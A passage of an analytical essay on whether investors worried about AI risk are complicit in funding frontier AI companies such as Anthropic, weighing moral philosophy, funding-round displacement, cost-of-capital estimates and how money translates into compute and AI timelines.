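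An investor who buys new shares fits Kutz's account fairly well, because he knowingly contributes to a funding round meant to pay for building AI models. He might object that he only intended to keep out worse investors, but he does so by supplying the money himself. He is like an airman who joins a bombing raid to keep a more ruthless bomb-aimer out of the seat. We should think better of the airman for his motive, but he has still taken part in the raid. Likewise, an investor who publicly opposes the company's present course shows that he wants it to change, but he has still helped to fund that course.

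The account fits a secondary purchase less well. A person who buys existing shares, with no vote and no contact with the founders, contributes nothing that the company uses. She hopes to gain from what the company does, but it is a stretch to say she intends to help do it.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish people who commit a wrong together, such as conspirators, from those who knowingly contribute to a wrong that others commit, and they keep the word "complicity" for the second group. Others may connive at a wrong, condone it or keep company with the wrongdoer without contributing anything. How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly he acted, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

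A minority shareholder who criticises the company in public does well on some of these measures and badly on others. He does not condone its course, and he shares only part of its purpose. But he invested freely, he knew what the money was for, and by his own account the possible harm is enormous. His contribution depends on his role. The lead investor in a company's first round is more central to the project than someone who adds a small sum through a special-purpose vehicle, even if both paid for new shares.

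Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can sometimes be the right choice. They discuss the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994. People who had carried out the genocide controlled many of them and took some of the aid. Some aid workers left, and others stayed to treat the sick. Those who stayed helped murderers to some extent, but may still have been right to stay. An investor could make the same argument for buying a stake to influence a company, but he would have to show that he achieved something comparable to treating the sick. Tallinn himself claims little influence over Anthropic's decisions.

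Kutz's theory and theirs both assume that the group is doing wrong. If Anthropic's founders are correct that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer, an investor who helps them is not complicit in any wrongdoing. If they are mistaken but reasoned carefully, it is less clear that they are doing wrong, and so less clear what the investor would be complicit in. Dai thought the project increased the risk of extinction. Tallinn cannot easily use the founders' defence, because he has said he is not sure anyone should be doing what Anthropic does.

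### Integrity, and George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, invented a case much like the worried investor's. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears from an older colleague about a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. Under utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, George should take the job. Tallinn's hope of displacing "money that doesn't care" rests on the same argument.

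Williams objects that the utilitarian treats George's deepest commitments as one more set of preferences to add to everybody else's, and so asks him to set them aside whenever other people's plans make that efficient. He argues that a person has a special responsibility for what he himself does, and that nobody can live with integrity if he must always do whatever produces the best outcome given other people's projects. He does not say that George's refusal would lead to better results.

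This describes Dai's second reason well. He thought the activity was dangerous and did not want to be personally involved in it, whatever other investors did. The idea is much less helpful for judging Tallinn. Integrity in Williams's sense depends on a person's own commitments, and Tallinn had spent years investing in AI companies to steer them, so buying the shares may have expressed his commitments. The charge would be stronger against someone who had devoted her life to stopping AI development, told others not to work on it, and bought shares without hoping to influence anyone.

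Public criticism does more to protect a shareholder's integrity than to reduce his complicity. If he kept quiet about the danger, he would be letting the investment change how he lives. By continuing to say that the company should stop, he stays true to his convictions at some financial risk, but he still has to explain why they allow him to buy the shares.

### The profit itself

William Irvine (1987), in *The Ethics of Investing*, judges an investment by whether it enables others to do wrong, and rejects the simpler rule that it is always wrong to own shares in a company that does wrong. By this test, an early investor in Anthropic needs to justify the investment, while someone who buys a few listed shares mostly does not. Joakim Sandberg (2008), in a book also called *The Ethics of Investing*, doubts that avoiding a company's shares achieves much, because one person doing so seldom affects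 what the company can do. Neither argument fully explains the feeling that the profit itself is tainted, even when the buyer enabled no wrongdoing.

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Daniel Butt (2007) offers a partial explanation, arguing that people who benefit from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they did not cause it. For shares, this would mean that a holder may have to give up the gains even if accepting them was not wrong. The argument fits AI awkwardly because the people at risk include almost everybody, most of the harm has not happened, and an extinction would leave no one to compensate. To meet such a duty, an investor would have to spend the gains on reducing the danger before the harm happens, as Tallinn intends to do.

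Dai's second objection to the profit concerns incentives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed that governments supervise AI companies while people and states around the world buy shares in them. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises the exchange that followed. Dai argued that the plan would reward AI companies' leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom replied that society does not currently tax people for adding to that risk, and that it might be bad to punish them financially afterwards for following the incentives society gave them. He thought moral praise and blame were better tools, and he allowed for higher taxes as long as they did not approach 100 per cent.

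Bostrom's answer is a good argument against confiscation, but it does little to defend a worried investor. If praise and blame are the right tools, critics are entitled to blame people who expected the harm and invested anyway. Those investors cannot plead ignorance, as someone who had never thought about the danger could.

### The consequentialist answer

A consequentialist can accept most of Dai's case. Misleading recruits, losing one's independence and rewarding reckless founders are all effects, and they count against investing even if the money itself changes nothing. She will reject any objection that remains after all the effects are counted. If a refusal protects nobody, she will say that the refuser has put his own moral purity ahead of the people his money could have helped.

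Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the opposite attitude, which the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn expressed when he wrote that a lie might come into the world but not through him. Glover worries that a person who follows such a rule can put their own record above other people's lives. This worry has force here because the sums are large. Even if dilution had removed two-thirds of the roughly 1,500-fold rise in Anthropic's valuation, a $100,000 investment by Dai would have become about $50 million, enough to fund a sizeable research group for years.

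Dai recognizes that people who refuse to profit from something wrong tend to end up with less wealth than people who accept, and so with less say over what happens next. He compares his dilemma with the "strategy-stealing" argument in AI safety, which holds that people could keep their share of influence in a world with hostile AI systems by copying whatever those systems do to gain power. He asks how he is supposed to copy a system that gains power by doing something he considers unethical.

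That is a serious objection to a general habit of refusing, but it would also excuse a great deal. George could take the weapons job and donate his salary, and his successor could take a worse job for a higher salary. Most people think there is some work they should not do, even if someone keener would do it instead and they would give the pay to charity. They disagree about whether buying a minority stake in an AI company is close enough to doing such work. The answer is clearer for the lead investor in a first round than for someone who buys ten shares on the stock market.

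## Would the founders have raised the money anyway?

Tallinn's claim that somebody else would have supplied his money can be true of one funding round and false of another at the same company, so it helps to write displacement as a fraction, *d*, the share of an investment that others would have supplied anyway. If an investor puts in a sum *I*, the company ends up with (1 − *d*) × *I* more than it would have had without him, which is nothing when *d* is 1 and the full sum when *d* is 0.

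### Displacement in different rounds

Suppose a worried investor offers $10 million to a company that wants to raise $100 million.

In an oversubscribed round of fixed size, other people have already offered $140 million and the founders will take only $100 million. If the worried investor withdraws, the founders give his place to someone they would have turned away. The company gets $100 million either way, so *d* is 1.

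If the round expands to take all offers, the founders accept $150 million with him and $140 million without him, so *d* is 0. AI companies often have a reason to expand a round this way, because they can spend almost any sum on computing power. Founders who dislike dilution may expand the round by less than his $10 million. If they accept $144 million with him and $140 million without him, his investment adds $4 million, and *d* is 0.6.

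In a round that would fail without the worried investor, other people have offered $95 million on condition that the total reaches $100 million. His $10 million brings the total to $105 million, and without it the company gets nothing. His investment therefore adds $105 million, so *d* is −9.5. A negative *d* means that he drew in other people's money instead of replacing it. A lead investor can have the same effect on a smaller scale if others join because he has examined the company and agreed a price.

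An investor rarely knows which kind of round he is in. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the round is oversubscribed and fixed, and a 10 per cent chance that it would fail without him. His expected contribution is then a tenth of $105 million, or $10.5 million, which is slightly more than he invests. The founders would probably have raised the money anyway, but his expected contribution is as large as if nobody could have replaced him. It would fall to about $1 million only if he were 99 per cent sure that the round would succeed without him.

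### The price of the shares

An extra bidder can help the founders even when *d* is 1, because competition raises the price. Suppose they can raise $100 million by selling 20 per cent of the company, at a post-money valuation of $500 million. If another bidder pushes the valuation up to $1 billion, they get the same $100 million for 10 per cent. The company can sell another 10 per cent later without diluting its existing owners more than the 20 per cent sale would have.

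Tallinn's investment could also have made Anthropic's later fundraising slightly more expensive. He thinks the founders might have been able to get a better valuation elsewhere in 2021. If so, they gave up more of the company to have him as an investor. The reported valuations differ too much to test this. PitchBook gives $461 million, Äripäev gives $623 million, and a Taiwanese news report, 鉅亨網's *Anthropic估值4年暴增380倍*, gives about $1 billion, which matches Dai's recollection.

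### Anthropic's fundraising from 2021 to 2026

The table's figures for most of the private rounds come from *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* (Singh), and those for the public offering come from Hindustan Times. The last column is the sum raised divided by the valuation, assuming each valuation is post-money.

| Round | Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Share of company sold |
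|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | 27% |
| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | $3 billion | 19% |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Series D | Late 2023 to early 2024 | $750 million | $18 billion | 4% |
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 6% |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
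| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| Public offering | November 2026 | $79.4 billion | $1.5 trillion | 5% |

Anthropic raised six times as much in its Series D as in its Series A and sold a much smaller share of the company. But raising money was not always easy in those years. Individuals supplied most of the first two rounds, and no venture capital firm led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023. *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* (Clark, 2023) reported in March that Spark was leading a $300 million investment, after Google had put in $400 million. The round had grown to $450 million by May.

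OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. According to Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), this put most venture firms off investing in a competitor, because they feared spending billions on an also-ran. Anthropic's early money had paid for a first version of Claude but was not enough for the training it needed to compete with ChatGPT. An investor who joined in early 2023 may therefore have made more difference than one who joined a year later.

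Some firms changed their minds quickly. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* reports that Iconiq, which manages money for wealthy families, declined to join the Series E, regretted it within two months, and then invested $3 billion to lead the Series F. Because large firms hesitated, smaller ones also got in, so a well-known investor who stays out may be replaced by someone the founders have never heard of. Sol Bier, who ran a tiny fund with money from friends and family, heard about the Series C through engineers he knew and raised $50 million to take part.

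A company's valuation can be low even when money isn't scarce. When Anthropic was raising its Series D, some people in Silicon Valley suspected that it was struggling. *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* (Albergotti, 2024) gave a different explanation: some earlier investors would receive extra shares if the valuation passed certain thresholds, so the founders had a reason to keep it low.

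Large technology companies have also put in sums that no individual could match. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion in instalments from 2023, then another $5 billion in 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. These companies sell Anthropic computing power or chips, so they have reasons to invest that a pension fund lacks.

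By 2026 Anthropic and its main competitors were taking much of the world's venture capital. *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026) puts total venture investment in the first quarter at $300 billion. The four companies in the title are OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo. With sums this large, a worried individual investing $10 million could expect a displacement close to 1, meaning that the companies would have raised nearly all of that money anyway.

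On 12 November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reported orders for about six times the shares available in Anthropic's public offering. That seems to settle the matter for listed shares, but Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders for $81 Billion*, warned that such orders are padded and not binding. Investors who expect to receive a fraction of what they request tend to request too much.

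But the size of the offering was not fixed. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most $64.4 billion. It sold about 980 million at $83, raising almost $17 billion more than that maximum. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* treats the higher price as a sign of strong demand. So although any one buyer was easy to replace, buyers together affected both the price and the number of shares sold.

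Anthropic could use the extra money even though it already had plenty. The Tech Portal reports that the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

### Other founders, and companies that did not last

Tallinn's claim is about prominent AI founders in general, so Anthropic's record alone cannot establish it. Several people who left OpenAI later raised large sums before they had a product to sell. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within three months. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. In July 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab at a $12 billion valuation, three months before it released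 a product.

The pattern continued in 2026 and extended to founders from other companies. Humans&, whose founders included former Anthropic and xAI researchers, raised $480 million in January, when it was a few months old. In March, AMI Labs raised about $1 billion to pursue the ideas of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Former DeepMind researchers have founded more than a dozen companies since 2021, according to Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced*.

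But a list of successful fundraisers is a biased sample, because it leaves out anyone who tried and failed. Including companies that raised money and then disappointed their investors partly corrects this. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. David Luan, a former vice-president of OpenAI, co-founded Adept, which raised $65 million in April 2022 and $350 million in March 2023. Amazon hired him and much of his team in June 2024.

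Inflection and Adept support Tallinn's claim, since investors funded both before anyone could tell whether they would succeed. They also show that a company can raise one large round and still fail to raise the much larger sums it needs later. An investor worried about AI who joins a struggling company's third round might be keeping it independent, even if its founders raised the first round easily.

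Adept's first round is also the closest comparison with Anthropic's. Venture firms led it, and it took place before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that a former OpenAI executive could raise venture money at around that time. But it came eleven months after Anthropic's Series A and was about half the size, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could have raised $124 million from venture firms.

DeepMind's early years fit the claim much less well. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021) that the investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of its first £2 million. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had gone without pay for a couple of years because the company could not raise enough. He was not yet famous outside the games industry, and few investors believed in general AI. An investor in DeepMind in 2011 was harder to replace than anyone who has bought shares in Anthropic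 since 2025, though the sums were far smaller.

Hassabis is prominent today partly because people funded him earlier. If we count founders as prominent only when they went on to raise a lot of money, then prominent founders can raise money by definition. A fair test would use the reputation founders had when they asked for the money. Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and his co-founders had helped build GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. They were prominent among AI researchers, but it is unclear whether investors in 2021 knew enough to be impressed.

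### What happened in 2021

One of Tallinn's critics argued that the founders would have had a harder time if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not invested, especially if people worried about AI had also refused to support the company in other ways. After Tallinn insisted that the founders could have raised as much without him, the critic accepted that venture firms were probably interested enough to supply a few hundred million dollars.

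The critic may have conceded too much by accepting that the founders would have raised the money anyway. *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), a 20VC interview with an early Anthropic investor then at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes how 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down. According to 鉅亨網, most of them told the founders that the direction was good but lacked proof, and one investor asked what GPT-3 was. The founders had hoped for $500 million and cut their target to $100 million.

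Midha has an interest in this story, because he looks more far-sighted if more firms refused. But others remember that year similarly. Daniela Amodei told Forbes that AI "was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in. Mint reports that some leading firms disliked how much capital the business needed. Newcomer adds that they distrusted its unusual structure and thought it cared more about safety than making money.

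Those recollections all date from after Anthropic's success, when a story of early rejection is appealing to tell. But in the week Anthropic launched, Matt Clifford, who helps people start technology companies, wrote in Thoughts in Between's *TiB 167* that it was almost conventional wisdom that start-ups could not usefully compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on general AI. He did not discuss who had offered money, but investors who believed this would have had little reason to fund a new competitor.

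If the founders wanted $500 million and got $124 million, they probably turned away little money they considered acceptable. Their round would then have been closer to one that expands to take all offers than to an oversubscribed one, and *d* would have been low. But the $124 million exceeded their revised target, so the round would probably have gone ahead, at a smaller size, without any one ordinary investor. It is less certain that it would have gone ahead without its lead investor.

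Tallinn's view that the founders wanted to keep venture capital's profit motive at a distance would explain why the first two rounds included so little venture money, but it fits poorly with the story that they approached 22 firms. Both accounts could be partly true. The founders may have preferred investors like Tallinn but also sought venture money, either because they needed it or because Tallinn asked Amodei to look for offers, as an unsourced story in Ámbito claims. If Tallinn did ask, and 21 firms refused, the refusals are evidence against his argument that the founders would have raised the money without him.

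Another rich individual might have invested in Tallinn's place. Eric Schmidt took part in the Series A, and Semafor notes a report that Hassabis, who runs a competitor, invested early. Bankman-Fried, who invested far more within a year, could have covered the entire Series A if he had been ready in time. In that case, considerably more of Tallinn's money would have displaced someone else's. But Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz also said they worried about AI. If the most likely replacement for one worried investor was another, Tallinn was not keeping out "money that doesn't care", and his best evidence that his cheque was replaceable assumes that others like him would not refuse to invest. That assumption matters when we judge a policy for the whole group.

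A displacement of nine-tenths therefore looks too high for the Series A. About a half is a more reasonable guess, though the evidence would allow a figure well above or below it. If Tallinn invested $60 million over two rounds, as Forbes estimates, a displacement of a half would mean he added $30 million, or about 4 per cent of what Anthropic had raised by April 2022. At nine-tenths, he would have added $6 million.

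### Buying or shunning listed shares

Most purchases of listed shares are secondary, but they can still affect the company through its cost of capital, the return investors require to hold its shares. A company should only take on projects it expects to earn more than that return.

Suppose a share costs $100 today, pays no dividend, and is expected to be worth $108 in a year. Investors then expect an 8 per cent return. If some holders sell for ethical reasons and the price has to fall to $99 before other people will buy, the buyers expect about 9.1 per cent. A project that would earn 8.5 per cent, which was worth funding before the sale, no longer is. Buying shares, by contrast, raises the price and lowers the return the company has to offer.

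*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates how large this effect is. It shows that the size depends mainly on what fraction of investors' wealth belongs to people who shun certain companies, what fraction of the economy those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market.

A simple textbook model shows how these combine. Let *f* be the fraction of wealth belonging to the investors who shun the companies, *x* the fraction of the market that they shun, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the shunned shares and the others. Let *P* be the extra return that shares usually pay over safe assets. If both groups of shares are equally volatile and all investors dislike risk equally, the shunned companies' cost of capital rises by roughly

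*P* × *x* × *f* / (1 − *f*) × (1 − ρ²).

The last factor matters most. If the two groups of shares were perfectly correlated, ρ would be 1 and the effect would be zero, because ordinary investors would willingly swap one group for the other. Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement better than divestment for dirty companies* quotes van Binsbergen as saying that the correlation in the real market is so high that some investors need almost no inducement to hold more of the shunned shares.

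Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 per cent of American stock market wealth and target about a quarter of firms, according to the summary in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025). The two economists estimate that this raises the targeted firms' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The textbook formula gives nearly the same answer if *P* is 6 per cent and ρ is 0.93. An earlier estimate, in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, was 0.35 basis points, and it rose only to 8 basis points with a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors.

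Berk and van Binsbergen also found no detectable difference in market data between the cost of capital for targeted firms and for others. Some researchers disagree. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a 2019 study in which companies with worse environmental, social and governance scores had higher expected returns. A score one standard deviation lower was associated with an expected return 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year.

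That is hundreds of times the other estimate, though the two do not measure quite the same thing. The smaller estimate comes from a model of what happens when a known fraction of investors sells. The larger is a correlation between scores and returns, and companies with poor scores may pay more for capital for other reasons, such as a greater chance of lawsuits. The 2019 study attributed most of the premium to the companies' characteristics rather than to their exposure to shared market risks, which answers part of this objection but does not show that ethical selling caused the premium.

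Applying either estimate to an AI company takes some care. Anthropic makes up far less than a quarter of the market, which reduces the effect of shunning it. But its shares are less interchangeable with the rest of the market than a large mixed portfolio is, which increases the effect.

Timing also matters, because the share price affects a company most directly when it is selling new shares. In Anthropic's offering, each dollar of the share price raised nearly $1 billion for the company. In a simple model, a share's price equals next year's payout divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. If that gap is 4 percentage points, a rise of 0.44 basis points in the required return would cut the price by 0.11 per cent and cost Anthropic about $87 million. That is about a thousandth of what the offering raised, and a great many investors would have to refuse to buy to produce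 it. On an ordinary trading day the company sells no new shares, so the price affects it mainly through future share sales, the value of its employees' stock, and any acquisitions it pays for in shares.

### Money that nobody else would supply

Research on ethical investors is usually about how they can do good, but its lessons also apply to avoiding harm. In *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, the economists Green and Roth (2025) study what happens when such investors compete to own socially valuable companies. An investor who buys the companies she admires will often buy ones that profit-seeking investors would have funded anyway. She then bids up the price, earns less and changes little. She does more good by looking for a socially valuable company that is not quite profitable enough to attract profit-seeking investors.

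Refusing to fund a harmful company does little if profit-seeking investors are eager to own it. Refusal has the most effect when ordinary investors have already turned the company down, which is also when investing in it does the most damage.

Some investors chose Anthropic in 2021 because it was unusually committed to safety. According to Newcomer, venture firms stayed away partly for that reason, which made these investors' money harder to replace. They cannot easily claim credit for backing a company that others avoided and also argue that somebody else would have funded it. They deserve more credit than Tallinn claims if Anthropic has made the outcome safer, or more blame than he accepts if it has made the outcome more dangerous.

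Green and Roth also argue that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value, because profits attract ordinary capital and free ethical investors to fund something else. Profits attract ordinary capital to harmful companies too. The early investors paid for the first version of Claude, which gave Anthropic something to show Google, Spark and Amazon. Some of the later billions may therefore have come because of the early millions, and a calculation of displacement for the Series A alone would not count them.

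An investor whose money is fully replaceable can still change a company if he gives up some of his return. Oehmke and Opp, in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, assume that profit-seeking capital is unlimited, and find that a responsible fund can then make companies reduce the harm they do only if it is willing to accept a lower return in exchange. Suppose founders can get $10 million from anyone for 2 per cent of their company. A worried investor might offer $10 million for 1 per cent, on condition that they spend part of the saving on safety tests. The founders have a reason to agree, because no investor who wants the full market return would match his price.

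### Very small chances of a large effect

Buyers of a few listed shares may conclude that they make no difference. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues against this kind of reasoning with an example about chickens. A butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, so only one customer in 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know where she comes in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be raised and killed. Her expected effect is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher had ordered each one separately.

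Share offerings can work in a similar way. Suppose a company's bankers add $1 billion of new shares for every $10 billion of orders. A $10,000 order then has a one in a million chance of triggering an extra $1 billion for the company, so its expected effect is $1,000. That is also the average effect of $10,000 of orders, and it makes *d* equal to 0.9. The buyer therefore cannot treat her expected contribution as zero, even though her order will almost certainly change nothing.

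In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response*, Mark Budolfson (2019) replies that the expected effect of one purchase can be much smaller than the average, because real supply chains contain waste and spare stock. A supermarket that throws away some of its chicken every week will not order less because one customer stops buying it, and the farm several steps further back is even less likely to be affected. A customer who knows this can tell that she is probably nowhere near a threshold, so she should not act as if every position in the sequence were equally likely.

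His reply somewhat weakens the share example. Banks know that investors pad their orders, so they discount those orders, and they are likely to pay more attention to a few large funds than to thousands of small buyers. They also round the price, and Anthropic's was a whole number of dollars. For these reasons, a $10,000 order can leave the price unchanged.

But rounding concentrates the effect of small orders in the rare cases where the total is close to a threshold, so an investor can dismiss her effect only if she knows she is not in one of them. Someone who read on 12 November that Anthropic's offering was six times oversubscribed could be confident that it would sell out without her, but she could not have known how close the bankers were to adding more shares. Within a week they had added 155 million. Her expected effect was small but real if the bankers gave small buyers' orders some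 weight in that decision, and close to zero if they gave them none.

Budolfson's reply is weaker for a private round with few investors. A $10 million cheque was 8 per cent of Anthropic's Series A, enough for the founders to notice if it were missing. Unless another investor was ready to put in the same amount, they would have had to find the money elsewhere or start with less.

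## Would AI arrive later if one company had less money?

If a worried investor stays away from an AI company and nobody replaces the money, dangerous AI will not necessarily arrive later. The money affects the timing only if the company turns it into computing power and researchers, these make its models more capable, and its progress changes the pace of the whole field. The effect can shrink at every step. It can also grow at the last step, because competitors react to each other.

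### From money to chips and researchers

A small company can turn money into computing power, or compute, faster than a large one. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives rough waiting times. A company spending less than about $30 million can rent chips from a cloud provider almost at once. Between $30 million and $1 billion, it often buys its own chips, which takes about six months. An investment of $3 billion requires a new data centre and takes one to two years. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion may also need a large power plant and takes two to three years, and $300 billion would require a new chip factory, which takes four or five years.

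Each tenfold increase therefore adds roughly a year to the wait, though Epoch AI says the true figure could be smaller. Some builders are also much faster than average. Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Anthropic could have turned its $124 million Series A into compute within months, but spending the $79.4 billion from its public offering on compute means waiting for buildings, electricity and chips. Some obstacles are unrelated to money. For example, Tallinn told Manifold in April 2026 that the war in Iran had disrupted energy supplies and put planned data centres in the Middle East in doubt.

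When chip factories are running at full capacity, extra money for one company mainly changes who gets the chips. If Anthropic outbids OpenAI for 10,000 of them, Anthropic speeds up, OpenAI slows down, and the field has as many chips as before. The higher price encourages manufacturers to expand, but upgrading a factory takes about two years. So even if nobody else would have supplied an investor's money, it may add little to the field's total compute in the short run. This argument is weaker for 2021, when Anthropic wanted few chips compared with the number cloud providers had available to rent.

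Much the same is true of experienced researchers. A company with more money can hire them, but often from its competitors. Tallinn noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended up paying billions to recruit AI talent. Those salaries probably moved more people between companies than they brought into the field, at least at first.

### From compute to more capable models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, methods the whole field shared, the developer's own methods, and features of the individual model.

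For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used for the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Shared improvements in method improved performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

The study also found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79. At that rate, a model that scores 50 per cent would have scored about 69 per cent with ten times the compute, about 44 per cent with half, and 49.9 per cent with 1 per cent less. Halving a company's budget would therefore noticeably weaken its models, but a small shortfall would barely affect them.

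A company with less money can partly compensate with better methods. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A poorer company can also wait, because the compute that major developers needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period.

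The estimates come from comparing existing models, not from an experiment that cut a company's budget. They also leave out the compute a model uses while working on an answer, which has become an important source of better performance. They are good evidence that a company needs a lot of compute to reach the frontier, but weaker evidence of how far a smaller budget would set it back.

### How much slower growth in compute would delay AI

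The most direct estimate of such a delay uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

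*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. If *E* is the compute spent on experiments, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

λ (lambda) measures how much experiments help, and β (beta) measures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out. When *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so both things that lengthen the horizon depend on compute. Since horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, the researchers conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen.

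They then applied this to OpenAI's forecasts of its spending, under which compute keeps growing at about the past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. A system that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

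The researchers tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single straight line relating the logarithms of compute and horizon fitted both families well, though it seemed to flatten for the largest models. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, growing from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

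The assumption most open to challenge is that compute, not labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. When Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which human researchers also matter, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems take over the research and make rapid progress on existing hardware. If that happens, a shortage of money would delay AI much less. METR has also measured faster growth since 2024 than over the whole earlier period, so the projected dates may be too late whether or not compute growth slows.

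Time horizons are imprecise as well. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, that interval covers about two years of progress.

The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might come to automate its own development, includes AI systems' contributions to the research. In an online discussion, one of its developers used it to estimate the effect of halting compute growth. If growth stopped at the start of 2027, AI would automate coding in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, the delay would be only about a year, because the companies would already have most of the compute they needed. A related calculation cut a company's research compute by 90 per cent and held it there. Progress then took about six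 times as long as it would have with compute frozen at its previous level, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8.

### What a small shortfall does

These scenarios all involve a large cut, or slower growth that compounds year after year, whereas one investor keeping his money leaves a company somewhat poorer but still growing.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues can be adapted to that case. Suppose a company's compute multiplies by *G* each year, and the company always has a fraction *s* less than it would have had with the investor's money. It then reaches each level of capability later by

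ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln(*G*) years.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grows about 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, a company with 1 per cent less compute would be less than five days behind, and a company with half the compute would be about ten and a half months behind.

If Tallinn added $30 million, or about 4 per cent, to Anthropic's early funding, a permanent 4 per cent shortfall would have set the company back by about 19 days. The delay could be shorter, since $30 million is a tiny share of what Anthropic raised later. It could also be much longer if a weaker start had deterred later investors. The formula does not cover a company that fails to get started.

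### Ninety minutes or eighty days

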